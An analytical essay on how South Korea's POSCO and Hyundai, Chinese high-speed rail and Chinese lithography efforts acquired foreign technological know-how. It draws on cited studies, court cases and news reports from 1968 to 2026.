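An integrated steelworks makes iron from ore, turns it into steel and rolls the steel into plate or sheet, all on one site. South Korea had none when the government and a state-owned company founded POSCO in April 1968. Seven Western companies were to design a steelworks at Pohang, on the east coast, and their governments were to lend the money.

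In March 1969 a World Bank report advised South Korea to postpone its planned steel mill. POSCO's first head, Park Tae-joon, recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *Empire of steel* that the bank had "said Korea was not capable of having an integrated steel mill." The lenders withdrew and the plan collapsed that autumn.

*Technological Learning from Japan in the Construction of Pohang Steelworks* (Abe, 2025) suggests that the bank was partly right. The Western companies had planned a plant producing 600,000 tonnes a year, when a single modern blast furnace could make a million or more. The planned plant had no ovens for making coke, the fuel for the furnace, so POSCO would have had to import all its coke. Even with skilled workers, its steel would have cost far more than the world price.

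South Korea then turned to Japan, which had promised it $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans when the two countries restored relations in 1965. Many Koreans regarded this money as reparations for colonial rule. The Pohang steelworks received $73.7 million of it and another $50 million in credit from Japan's Export-Import Bank, according to a history of Korean steel from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies. The two governments signed the agreement to finance the steelworks in December 1969. POSCO therefore lacked secure finance for the first 20 of the 62 months between its founding and its first iron.

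### Learning in Japanese mills

POSCO's engineers used the wait to learn. None of its founding staff had seen an integrated steelworks. In May 1968 eight of them toured Japanese mills. They then flew to Pittsburgh to review the Western plan with Japanese advisers, who found more than 100 faults in it. That winter POSCO sent eight employees, including at least one from the Pittsburgh team, to train at two Fuji Steel mills. Fuji gave them desks beside the plant managers and let them attend the morning management meetings.

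By July 1969 a Korean committee had produced a better plan, for 1.03 million tonnes a year. Three Japanese steelmakers then made it less ambitious. POSCO wanted continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into long slabs. The steelmakers advised the older method of pouring separate ingots, partly to save money and partly because beginners would struggle with the newest equipment. Japanese mills cast only 5.6 per cent of their own steel continuously in 1970.

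The report also explained how the Japanese engineers had calculated the size of each important machine. POSCO later used these methods to design its own extensions. Much of this know-how had probably gone unwritten only because nobody had needed to explain it to an outsider.

POSCO managed the construction of its steelworks and hired Korean builders instead of buying a turnkey plant. Japanese suppliers designed the equipment and guaranteed its performance, and a Korean engineer accompanied each Japanese adviser on site. Where possible, POSCO also kept the same people on one part of the works. Kim Jong-jin, for example, helped plan the mill that rolled hot steel into sheet, supervised the installation of its machinery, led a group of its workers training in Japan and then became its manager.

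Construction of this mill began in October 1970, but concrete piles soon broke or stuck in a layer of gravel, and the Japanese engineers on site could not solve the problem. A more senior engineer came from Japan and had the builders blast the gravel away with water jets as they drove the piles. The Japanese thought a delay of about three months was unavoidable, but POSCO made up much of it by ordering its managers to take turns supervising the pouring of 800 cubic metres of concrete a day.

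A group of 152 POSCO rolling workers trained in Japan. At the end of their course, the trainees ran a Japanese mill by themselves while Park Tae-joon watched. The mill at Pohang opened in October 1972, using imported slabs. The first iron flowed from the blast furnace on 9 June 1973 (Roh, *The lighting of Pohang Steel's No. 1 blast furnace*).

### How soon POSCO could manage alone

The second stage of the works, finished in May 1976, added 1.57 million tonnes of capacity. Foreign advisers spent 64,200 working days on it, compared with 119,007 on the first stage. POSCO needed about a third as much foreign help for each tonne of new capacity as before.

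For the third stage, which added 2.9 million tonnes, POSCO tried to do everything except the basic design, but had to call the Japanese back partway through. Its engineers had evidently not learned from building one steelworks with help how to manage a project nearly twice the size. The setback did not delay them for long, and they finished in December 1978. From the mid-1980s POSCO built a second steelworks, at Gwangyang, almost entirely on its own.

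Other countries bought steelworks without learning to build them. Abe cites a study of Turkey, which acquired several steelworks with foreign help between the late 1950s and early 1970s and ran them successfully, but had to hire foreigners again for every expansion. Learning to run a steelworks seems easier than learning to design one. POSCO learned to do both, probably because its engineers took part in every stage of the first project.

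POSCO overtook Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, in output in 1997. The research firm World Steel Dynamics ranked POSCO the world's most competitive steelmaker for 15 consecutive years to 2024, using measures that included processing costs and technical innovation. These rankings are better evidence of parity than output, which shows POSCO's growth but not its productivity. POSCO may have matched Japanese mills on cost well before its run at the top began, especially as all its equipment was fairly new.

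### A shipyard and two tankers at once

Hyundai's founder, Chung Ju-yung, ran a construction company and had wanted a shipyard since the mid-1960s. Japanese companies turned him down, and in 1969 a Japanese government team reported that large-scale shipbuilding would not be viable in South Korea.

In September 1971 Chung hired a new British consultancy, A&P Appledore, to design a yard at Ulsan, on the south-east coast. Appledore brought in Scott Lithgow, a Scottish shipbuilder, to supply drawings for a tanker of about 260,000 tons and train Hyundai's staff. The consultancy contract cost a small commission on sales plus $1.7 million, about a twentieth of the first tanker's price.

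Hyundai found money harder to get than know-how. Barclays Bank required a British government guarantee for its loan, which Hyundai could get only if it had a customer. The Greek shipowner George Livanos agreed to buy two tankers at a low price. Banks in France, Spain, West Germany and Sweden also lent money, on condition that Hyundai bought equipment from their countries.

Hyundai planned to send about 54 managers and foremen to Scotland for six months' training. Of the first 27, only five had worked in shipbuilding. The trainees bought the largest photocopier they could find and copied everything the contract allowed, including work schedules and instructions for the shop floor. The drawings alone were not enough, because ship drawings leave out much that experienced builders already know. The drawings were also in feet and inches, whereas Hyundai used metric units.

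Work on the yard began in earnest in March 1972, and a Danish shipbuilder, Kurt Schou, came to run it with four Danish engineers. The first building was a training centre, where new workers took a six-month course. British shipyard apprenticeships lasted five years, partly because apprentices were cheap labour, so their length is a poor guide to how long the skills took to learn.

Hyundai started building the first tanker in March 1973, before the dock was finished. The giant crane was not ready to lower a 50-ton section of the bow into the dock, so workers eased it down a ramp on a trailer while a bulldozer held it back. When they tried to join the front and back halves of the ship, the halves did not fit. Scott Lithgow had joined them perfectly on its first attempt, even though it did so afloat. Hyundai's workers carried out 104 experiments on site before they finished the first two ships.

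Hyundai Heavy Industries' *Our Heritage* celebrates the completion of the yard and both tankers in two years and three months. But Livanos did not receive the first tanker until autumn 1974, a few months late, after further trouble with its machinery. He refused the second, which was also late, but the oil crisis had by then destroyed the tanker market, so he had good reason to refuse even a well-built ship. Hyundai kept it and two others that another customer rejected, and started a shipping company to operate them.

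Some of the speed came from driving the workforce hard. People worked 16-hour days, and 34 workers died in accidents in 1973 alone.

### From tankers to complex ships

A very large tanker is a simple ship, and Hyundai built its first two from a Scott Lithgow design. For later tankers it used drawings and training from the Japanese company Kawasaki, whose methods suited the new yard better. Schou left in 1976, and a Korean succeeded him. Hyundai made its first marine engine in 1979.

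In May 1992 South Korea was still the world's second-largest shipbuilder, according to Maritime Reporter's *Boom Times for Korean Shipbuilding* (1992). By most accounts, it first won more orders than Japan in 1993, nineteen years after Hyundai's first delivery, and took a lasting lead around 2000.

Orders depend on prices and exchange rates as well as skill, so they are only a rough measure of parity. But Korean yards were also taking on ships that needed far more design work than the tankers of 1974. By 1995 the four largest yards could all offer designs that met new American rules on tanker safety, according to Digital Wave Publishing. MarineLink reports that Samsung's yard won an order for a drillship, which drills for oil in deep water, for delivery in 1998.

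### Did the drive work?

POSCO and Hyundai are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show whether the government's policy worked in general. Lane compared all the targeted manufacturing industries with the others from 1967 to 1986. In simplified form, he estimated:

log(output) = industry effect + year effect + *b* × targeted + other factors

The industry effect allows for lasting differences in size between industries, and the year effect for booms and slumps that affected all of them. "Targeted" is 1 for an industry in the drive and 0 for any other. Lane estimated *b* separately for each year to show how far the gap between the two groups had changed since 1972. Before the drive *b* was close to zero, so the two groups had been growing at similar rates. If they would have continued to do so without the drive, the later values measure its effect.

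On average after 1972, targeted industries produced 128 per cent more than if they had grown only as fast as other industries. The estimate from Lane's less detailed data, which go back further, is about 77 per cent. Output per worker rose by up to 17 per cent relative to other industries. Prices rose more slowly in the targeted industries than elsewhere during the inflation of the 1970s, which left them nearly 10 per cent lower in relative terms.

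The gains outlasted the policy. The gap in output remained until at least 1986, and the targeted industries' exports improved most after 1979. In the early 1980s, factories in these industries were between 0 and 6 per cent more productive than others, depending on how Lane measured productivity, and the difference was clear on only three of his five measures.

These results don't show whether the country as a whole gained. Lane found that output and investment kept growing in the other industries, but those industries might have grown faster with a larger share of the cheap credit. Yoo (1990), which Lane cites, argued that the drive may have made South Korea's exports perform worse than those of comparable economies. Lane's own international comparison found that Korean heavy industries were more likely than similar ones abroad to become strong exporters. This comparison answers part of the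 objection but doesn't measure what the subsidies cost the rest of the country.

The results also do not show how much of the gain came from know-how, because investment in the targeted industries rose by about 81 per cent relative to the others, and workers with more machinery usually produce more even without more skill. Lane does find signs that factories learned from experience and from one another.

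### Why production started so quickly

Steelmaking was a mature technology, and much of the know-how came with the equipment. The Korea Times (2010) notes that POSCO could easily buy the process from machinery suppliers and consultants. The Soviet Union had also used American designs for its steelworks at Magnitogorsk. Unlike Tupolev's engineers, neither POSCO nor Hyundai had to work out how to make something from a finished example.

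Foreign companies were also willing to sell. Japanese equipment makers wanted export orders, European banks were financing their own countries' exports, and Scott Lithgow was short of money. The sellers let Koreans work beside experienced people, who could show them what the drawings left out. Where the Koreans had less of this help, the work went less well, as with the two halves of the first tanker.

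| Date | Steel (POSCO) | Ships (Hyundai) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 1968 | September 1971 |
| First working unit | June 1973 | autumn 1974 |
| Volume production | 1974 | about 1976 |
| Parity | by 2010 at the latest | between 1993 and about 2000 |

The date for volume production of steel is based on exports, which POSCO says had passed $100 million by the end of 1974. The date for ships is less certain because Hyundai kept delivering tankers late for several years. Counting from Chung's first plans in the 1960s would make Hyundai's timeline about five years longer, but he spent most of those years looking for partners and money.

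## Chinese high-speed rail

The Chinese engineers who began copying foreign high-speed trains in 2004 had been building trains all their careers, whereas POSCO's founding staff had never seen an integrated steelworks. The Ministry of Railways, which controlled the whole network, could also set the terms on which foreign companies taught them. By 2010 Chinese factories were producing high-speed trains in large numbers, and by 2017 China was running trains of its own design at 350 km/h.

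### What China already had

In *Philosophical Reflection on Innovation and Development of China's High-speed Railway* (2021), the former railway minister Fu Zhihuan writes that China's railway industry had designed at least 20 kinds of locomotive and built tens of thousands of carriages since the 1950s. It had a circular test track in Beijing from 1958 and, from 1992, a rig for running carriages at high speed on rollers. Some foreign companies came to China to test their products on this equipment.

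Politics and lack of money delayed high-speed rail for years. The ministry proposed research on it in 1990, with a line from Beijing to Shanghai in mind. From 1998, officials argued for five years over whether the line should use magnetic levitation, in which magnets hold the train above the track. Construction of the line began only in 2008.

Meanwhile, engineers practised on a line in the north-east, where a Chinese-designed train, the China Star, reached 321.5 km/h in a test. But its bearings overheated at top speed and it needed repairs more often than the international standard allowed, according to *Heading Off Track*, a report by ITIF, an American think tank that strongly opposes China's industrial policy. The ministry judged the core technology immature. In 2004 Chinese trains still ran at no more than 160 km/h in normal service, according to Caixin's *Blindfolds and Bullet Trains*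 (2011).

Fu was minister while engineers were developing the China Star, so he had reason to stress what China could do without foreign help. Still, the test shows that the engineers could already build a very fast train, though not a reliable one.

### One buyer and four sellers

On 17 June 2004 the ministry invited bids for trains that could run at 200 km/h. According to Barrett's *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (2014), foreign companies had to sign a technology transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer before bidding, and the finished trains had to carry a Chinese brand. The Chinese manufacturers belonged to two state-owned groups, CSR and CNR, which later merged to form CRRC.

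Siemens of Germany asked for 350 million yuan per train plus €390 million for the technology, and left as many as 50 items in the tender unanswered. China's railway ministry gave it no order and bought trains from Alstom of France, Bombardier of Canada and a Japanese group led by Kawasaki Heavy Industries. In 2005 Siemens offered lower prices and promised to transfer its technology in full, and it won an order for 60 trains that could run at 300 km/h.

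The Japanese companies Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo had refused to sell the ministry their technology, but Kawasaki was willing. According to ITIF, executives at Kawasaki and Siemens feared that a competitor would take any order they turned down, and expected that Chinese companies would need many years, perhaps decades, to become serious rivals. ITIF calls these deals forced technology transfer and says they broke World Trade Organization rules.

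Xinmin Weekly (2026) argues that this bargaining power is a large part of why China absorbed foreign trains much faster than foreign cars or airliners. It adds that the China Star gave the ministry leverage, since China could develop this domestic train if the talks failed. COMAC had less power over the C919's suppliers, which also sold to Airbus and Boeing.

### The Kawasaki order

In October 2004 the ministry ordered 60 trains based on Kawasaki's E2-1000 bullet train for 9.3 billion yuan. That was 155 million yuan each, less than half what Siemens had asked for a faster model. Kawasaki was to build three trains in Japan and send parts for six more. CSR's Sifang works in Qingdao would assemble those six and then build the other 51 itself.

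This sequence let Sifang's workers learn one job at a time. They first had complete trains to examine, then practised assembly with parts from an experienced factory, and only later had to rely on Chinese-made parts. Kawasaki trained dozens of CSR engineers in Japan, some of whom later helped set up the Qingdao factory. In February 2005, Kawasaki and Sifang formed a joint engineering company, each holding 39 per cent (Kawasaki Heavy Industries' *Joint Venture for Rolling Stock Engineering Company in China* (2005)).

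Alstom's order was also for 60 trains, split in the same way. According to Alstom's *From Savigliano to Changchun* (2006), the company helped its Chinese partner choose 40 European suppliers of parts such as doors and brakes, and helped those suppliers find their own Chinese partners. The Stalingrad tractor plant and the Yerevan memory factory had both suffered because nobody had taught their suppliers.

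The new trains began carrying passengers in 2007. CSR ended its cooperation with Kawasaki in 2008 and went on developing faster versions. By 2010, Sifang was producing more than two trains a week.

### The how but not the why

*International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) describes a typical contract, under which Chinese and foreign engineers adapted the train to Chinese conditions together. The Chinese company also received the drawings, manufacturing instructions and training for its engineers, who learned "the how but not the why of building trains".

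Fu likewise says that the foreign companies supplied everything a factory needed to make a good copy, including methods of testing and quality control. But they withheld the design calculations, the test data, the reasons for choosing important values, and the control software. For some time Chinese engineers needed foreign help even to adjust the trains' main settings.

According to Fu, the foreign companies also refused to transfer the key technology for air brakes, motor control electronics, and bogies, the frames that hold a carriage's wheels and suspension. This claim seems too broad. Lin and colleagues quote a railway yearbook recording that one CNR factory received Toshiba's technology for motors, motor controls and bogies. ITIF reports that Alstom gradually moved production of motors and brakes to Chinese suppliers. Chinese factories may have received the drawings for many of these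 parts without the reasoning behind the designs.

Little of what the companies withheld was tacit knowledge. Most of what they kept secret was already written down, including calculations, test results and software. Chinese engineers had to work it out again by testing and reverse engineering, which took time.

### Did the transfer help others to innovate?

Lin and colleagues used patents to measure how much new work followed the 2004 transfer. CSR and CNR had 33 subsidiaries in 25 cities, and the foreign technology covered some patent categories but not others. Lin and colleagues could therefore compare cities that received technology with other cities, the transferred technologies with other technologies, and the years before and after 2004. In simplified form, they estimated:

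log(patents) = *b* × *city* × *technology* × *after* + other factors

*City* is 1 for a city with a CSR or CNR subsidiary, *technology* is 1 for a category that covers transferred technology, and *after* is 1 for the years after the transfer. Each is otherwise 0. *b* therefore measures the extra growth found only where all three equal 1. Their figures for the average number of patents per city roughly illustrate this.

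| Cities and technologies | 2004 | 2010 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving cities, transferred technologies | 63 | 384 | 6.1 times |
| Receiving cities, other technologies | 1,604 | 5,759 | 3.6 times |
| Other cities, transferred technologies | 12 | 53 | 4.5 times |
| Other cities, other technologies | 243 | 858 | 3.5 times |

Patents in the transferred technologies grew about 1.35 times as fast in receiving cities as elsewhere. Patents in other technologies hardly differed between the two groups, so a general rise in inventiveness in receiving cities does not explain the gap. The full estimate, using every year from 1996, is a 42 per cent increase. It falls to 20 per cent when patents from CSR, CNR and the ministry's certified suppliers are excluded, which suggests that companies outside the railway industry also gained.

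Companies outside the rail industry gained almost exclusively in cities where universities had patented related research before the transfer. Being near a city that received the technology made no clear difference. The published version, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin and colleagues, 2021), also found higher productivity and revenue among nearby firms, and concludes that absorptive capacity matters.

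Repeating the analysis with randomly chosen technologies produced a significant increase in only 3 of 100 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be chance. But China was also building railways rapidly, and from 2008 the Ministry of Science put nearly 10 billion yuan into high-speed rail research at universities and laboratories. Some of the extra patents may be due to this money rather than the transfer. The patents are also weak evidence of know-how, since many covered small changes to a product's shape or structure.

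### Whose train was it?

In 2010 Sifang introduced the CRH380A, which reached 486.1 km/h in a test that December. Luo Bin, an engineer at Sifang, said it had "nothing at all to do with Shinkansen", the Japanese bullet train. Kawasaki disagreed. It said its contracts allowed China to use the technology only at home, while Chinese companies were preparing to export the trains and had filed 21 international patent applications.

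Several Chinese statements support Kawasaki's account of the design's origin. The ministry told The Wall Street Journal in 2010 that Chinese industry had produced the new trains by learning from foreign technology and "re-innovating" it (Planetizen, *Chinese HSR Producers Accused of Copying Technology*, 2010). Zhou Yimin, a former deputy head of the ministry's high-speed department, said in 2011 that the essential technology was foreign. A Kyodo report cited in Gao's *China to buy bullet trains made with Kawasaki tech* had described Sifang's 2009 order for 140 trains that could run at 350 km/h as using Kawasaki's technology.

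But Sifang had also done real engineering. *Research, development and prospect of China high-speed train* (Ding, Chen and Liu, 2020), written by three Sifang employees, reports that the company's engineers reshaped the train's body and strengthened it to withstand the greater air pressure at higher speeds. The CRH380A was probably a heavily modified Japanese design, more than a copy but less than Luo claimed. Kawasaki planned to sue for patent infringement but had backed down by 2013 (Fortune, 2013), so no court settled the matter.

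### The Wenzhou collision

In July 2011, one high-speed train ran into the back of another during a storm near Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring nearly 200. Around 2004, Kawasaki's chairman, Tadaharu Ohashi, had advised China not to rush, because Japan had taken 30 years to raise its trains' speed to 300 km/h.

There is good evidence that the ministry took risks to go faster. Zhou said the CRH380 trains should not have exceeded 300 km/h, and that the ministry got them to 350 by using up the safety margins of the foreign originals. The ministry also ran Alstom's trains at 250 km/h instead of the recommended 200 and skipped some recommended maintenance.

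The collision is weaker evidence against running trains fast, because neither train was a CRH380 and signals are supposed to keep trains apart at any speed. It may be better evidence that China had quickly installed equipment it did not fully understand. Areddy and Shirouzu, in *China Bullet Trains Trip on Technology*, reported that the network's signalling included imported parts that local engineers could not fully understand. That does not prove those parts caused the crash, but engineers who have learned only how to install a system may not foresee how it can fail.

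Fu writes that the ministry afterwards stopped rushing construction and put quality first. Ding and colleagues report that by 2020 Chinese high-speed trains had run nine billion kilometres and carried passengers on ten billion journeys. Even counting the deaths at Wenzhou, the death rate is low. Haste probably made the early network less safe, but China did not need Japan's 30 years to make it safer.

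### Fuxing and the CR450

The imported trains had left the railways with four incompatible designs, with different couplings, wheels and controls. In 2013 the national railway company began work on a single Chinese standard design, which became the Fuxing. It entered service in 2017 and runs at up to 350 km/h.

By the time they built the Fuxing, Chinese engineers could replace technology that foreign companies had held back. Trains with Chinese motor drives and control networks were in their last trials around the end of 2014, according to a news item from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Fuxing had newly designed brakes, motor controls and network controls, and its wheels, axles and brake discs used Chinese materials. It is less clear when China could replace foreign bearings, which had caused problems on the China Star. Ding and colleagues do not list bearings among the Fuxing's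 new Chinese parts, and Fu wrote in 2021 that China still imported a few key components, without naming them.

The newest train, the CR450, should carry passengers at 400 km/h. Engineers finalised its design in December 2026 after 600,000 km of trials, in which one prototype reached 453 km/h (Xinhua, *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train*, 2026). The train still needed a type certificate and a manufacturing licence before volume production could start, according to People's Daily (2026).

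| Date | High-speed trains |
|---|---|
| Start | June 2004 |
| First working unit | by 2007 |
| Volume production | by 2010 |
| Parity | about 2017 |

The first working unit is defined here as a Chinese-built train based on a foreign design. The China Star ran earlier but never became reliable enough for mass production. The judgment of parity is based on the Fuxing's speed in service and its Chinese design, not on every component or on acceptance abroad. In 2016, for example, a Czech railway company ordered three slower trains from CRRC. They arrived in September 2019, more than a year late, and had still not passed European certification tests in 2021.

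Zhang Shuguang, a ministry spokesman, said in 2007 that China might have needed more than a decade to catch up without foreign technology. Even with it, Chinese engineers took about 13 years to put a fully redesigned train, the Fuxing, into service. The transfer may therefore have saved them little time in learning to design trains, but it gave passengers fast, modern trains for the ten years before the Fuxing was ready.

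## Hiring experienced engineers, and China's lithography programme

Kawasaki and Siemens taught Chinese engineers to build trains because China's railway ministry made it a condition of sale. When the owner of a technology refuses to teach it, others can still hire people who have worked with it. The engineers of the Osaka cotton mill, Samsung's returnees from America and the trainees Taiwan sent to RCA all fit the claim that know-how moves mainly with people. China's lithography programme is a current test of that claim, because it employs engineers hired from ASML, which is barred from selling China its most advanced machines.

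### Du Pont's German chemists

Before the First World War, six German firms made about three-quarters of the world's dyes, according to LearnChemE. When the United States entered the war, its government seized the German patents and let American manufacturers use them. Even with access to the patents, Du Pont, until then mainly an explosives company, struggled to make dyes.

After the First World War, Du Pont hired German dye chemists, and the German authorities issued warrants for their arrest. In a newspaper report of the time, *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*, Du Pont denied wanting trade secrets. It said it needed the chemists to interpret the patents and put them into practice, because the records at the patent office were often incomplete.

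The company had a legal reason to put it that way, but it was also admitting that the patents had not been enough. Some of what the patents left out was probably secret rather than tacit, but the chemists could supply both kinds of knowledge. Du Pont also had British help and several years of practice by then, so it might have succeeded without the Germans, though later.

### Liang Mong-song

Chip-makers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), with smaller numbers for newer processes. Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and helped develop its FinFET process, in which part of each transistor stands up from the silicon like a fin. He left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for promotion, according to AppleInsider.

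Liang officially joined Samsung in 2011. Samsung then went directly from 28 nm to 14 nm and won orders for an iPhone processor, according to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. TSMC's chairman admitted in January 2015 that his company would lose to Samsung in FinFET chips that year. Liang moved to SMIC, China's largest chip-maker, in 2017. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, credits him with helping SMIC advance five generations, from 28 nm to 7 nm.

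TSMC sued Liang, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year. According to CDRinfo, outside experts who compared the two companies' chips for the court found Samsung's 65 nm process quite different from TSMC's, its 45 nm to 28 nm processes more similar, and its 14 nm process more similar still. The court also forbade Liang to disclose information about TSMC's research staff, to keep Samsung from recruiting them (TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015)).

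Liang probably saved both employers time, but he shouldn't get all the credit. Samsung was probably already working on its 45 nm process when he left TSMC, so the resemblance seems to have begun without him. TSMC had almost no competition at 28 nm for nearly two years from 2012, even though Liang was already at Samsung. After he left, TSMC went on to 20 nm and 16 nm under its returning research chief, Chiang Shang-yi (TSMC). A company that can keep advancing after losing a senior engineer must hold most of its know-how elsewhere.

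Liang also had help at SMIC. Wccftech says he brought 200 engineers with him. SMIC had already taken a good deal from TSMC years earlier. An American jury found against it on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims (LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*). SMIC made its 7 nm chips on foreign machines, and Fortune (2024) reported that American officials had seen no evidence that it could make them in large numbers.

### Two kinds of lithography machine

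A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, and focuses the pattern on a wafer. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly:

width = *k* × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor *k* depends on the rest of the process and is about 0.3 in a good factory.

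Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises NA to about 1.35, which gives lines some 43 nm wide. To print anything finer, a chip-maker has to expose the same layer several times, with each pattern lined up exactly with the last. SMIC makes its 7 nm chips this way. (The "7 nm" is a marketing name and not the size of anything on the chip.)

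Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Even with a numerical aperture of only 0.33, they can print lines about 12 nm wide in one exposure. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into plasma at 200,000 °C. The mirrors take months to make and are so smooth that if one were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

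Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines for sale. It has never sold one to a customer in China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, does not allow it.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled most of a factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The engineers had tried and failed to match that size, so they built a machine many times larger to get more power.

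Former ASML engineers built the prototype. Recruiters looked for recently retired Chinese-born staff, and China's wider campaign for chip experts abroad offered signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name and then recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases. Anonymous sources with knowledge of the project told Reuters that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without these recruits. The sources may have overrated their colleagues, but Tupolev's engineers, who copied the B-29 without help from Boeing staff, were working on a far simpler machine.

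The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component successfully gets a bonus.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

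Reuters also names Lin Nan, a former ASML light-source specialist, among China's recruits, though Asia Times found no public evidence linking him to Shenzhen. Lin's team in China uses solid-state lasers, which Chinese industry already makes well, instead of the carbon dioxide lasers that ASML uses. The team converted 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable light, slightly more than a Dutch laboratory had managed in a comparable experiment but less than the 5.5 per cent a commercial machine needs.

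Newer announcements are less impressive than they sound. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts (Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts. The start-up expects mass production in three to five years. Korean experts doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years, and suggested that such announcements serve to attract funding and press the United States to lift its restrictions (Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Also in October, a senior executive at Huawei, the electronics company coordinating much of the work, acknowledged that China still relied on DUV (ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026)).

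### The first Chinese immersion machines

China has made more progress with DUV. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started producing immersion DUV machines (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). Aishengna had taken in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a newer one with links to Huawei. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025 (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*).

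Reuters called this mass production, but the first machines went to chip-makers for testing. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a factory needs high yield, high throughput, reliability over thousands of wafers, and accurate overlay, which is how closely each layer lines up with the one beneath. ASML's best immersion machines print 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says that the Chinese machine's design resembles an ASML model from 2008, and that nobody has published its throughput or overlay.

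Later reports are mixed. In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would make 12 machines by the end of 2026, a figure that may not cover the same machines as the earlier five. It also reported that the machines used projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026)). The lenses may have come from second-hand equipment. In November SMEE said that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its chip-printing machines were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). The share of Chinese components is a poor measure of progress, though, because a machine cannot print chips without a lens, however many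 of its other parts are Chinese.

### ASML's own timetable

| Date | ASML, EUV | China, EUV | China, immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1997 to 1999 | between 2015 and 2021 | 2002 (SMEE) or 2022 (Yuliangsheng) |
| First working unit | 2001 | early 2025, light only | by September 2025 |
| Volume production | 2019 | not by late 2026 | not by late 2026 |
| Parity | always the leader | not reached | not reached |

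ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and machines at research institutes from 2006, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until about 2019. The Shenzhen targets allow three to five years between the prototype and a working chip. They are ambitious but not absurd, since ASML took about five years to get from its prototype to machines that researchers could use. ASML then spent some 13 years making the machines powerful and reliable enough for a factory.

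AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses this history to estimate when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use. It treats China's 2025 EUV prototype as comparable to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC made 5 nm chips with EUV. Adding those years to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A similar calculation gives 2033 to 2036 for immersion machines good enough for 7 nm chips. The bank UBS expects high-volume DUV production sooner, within two to five years, but thinks EUV unlikely within ten (TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026)).

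The AI Futures estimate assumes that a latecomer moves at the pioneer's pace, which is the point in dispute, but it uses this assumption as a baseline to adjust. Chinese engineers know that EUV works and can skip dead ends such as xenon, which ASML tried before tin. They also have more secure funding than ASML, which nearly ran out of money. But their suppliers and customers have less experience than ASML's had.

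SMEE's history shows how much customers matter. The company began in 2002 and still had no immersion machine in commercial use two decades later. Lack of know-how was surely part of the reason, but Chinese chip-makers could also buy better machines from ASML. They had no reason to risk production on SMEE's, so its engineers could learn little from factory use. China's air force had similarly slowed development of the WS-10 engine by buying Russian engines. Export controls have since given Chinese chip-makers a reason to test domestic machines.

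### What hired engineers leave behind

In a 2021 survey by an American research centre, cited by AI Futures Project, seven experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chip-making equipment. They gave people about as much weight as the total for investment, blueprints and machines to examine. The sample is small, but the result agrees with what people close to the Shenzhen project told Reuters.

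An engineer from ASML can bring knowledge of how the machine fits together, which faults to expect and which approaches failed, but not the company's 5,100 suppliers. One of them, Zeiss, makes the EUV mirrors in a subsidiary that works only with ASML and whose staff have the polishing skills. Reuters' sources blamed the prototype's shortcomings largely on the difficulty of getting such optics, so hiring has helped least with a part that ASML has always bought from another company.

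Some know-how is also spread between the machine-maker and its customers. ASML engineers help install and maintain machines in chip factories, and a TSMC manager described the two companies as one team. When a wafer comes out faulty, people have to work out whether the lithography machine or one of the hundreds of other steps caused the fault. Chinese chip-makers have less practice at this with the newest processes. Huawei also isolates its teams from one another for secrecy, which stops recruits from passing on what they know.

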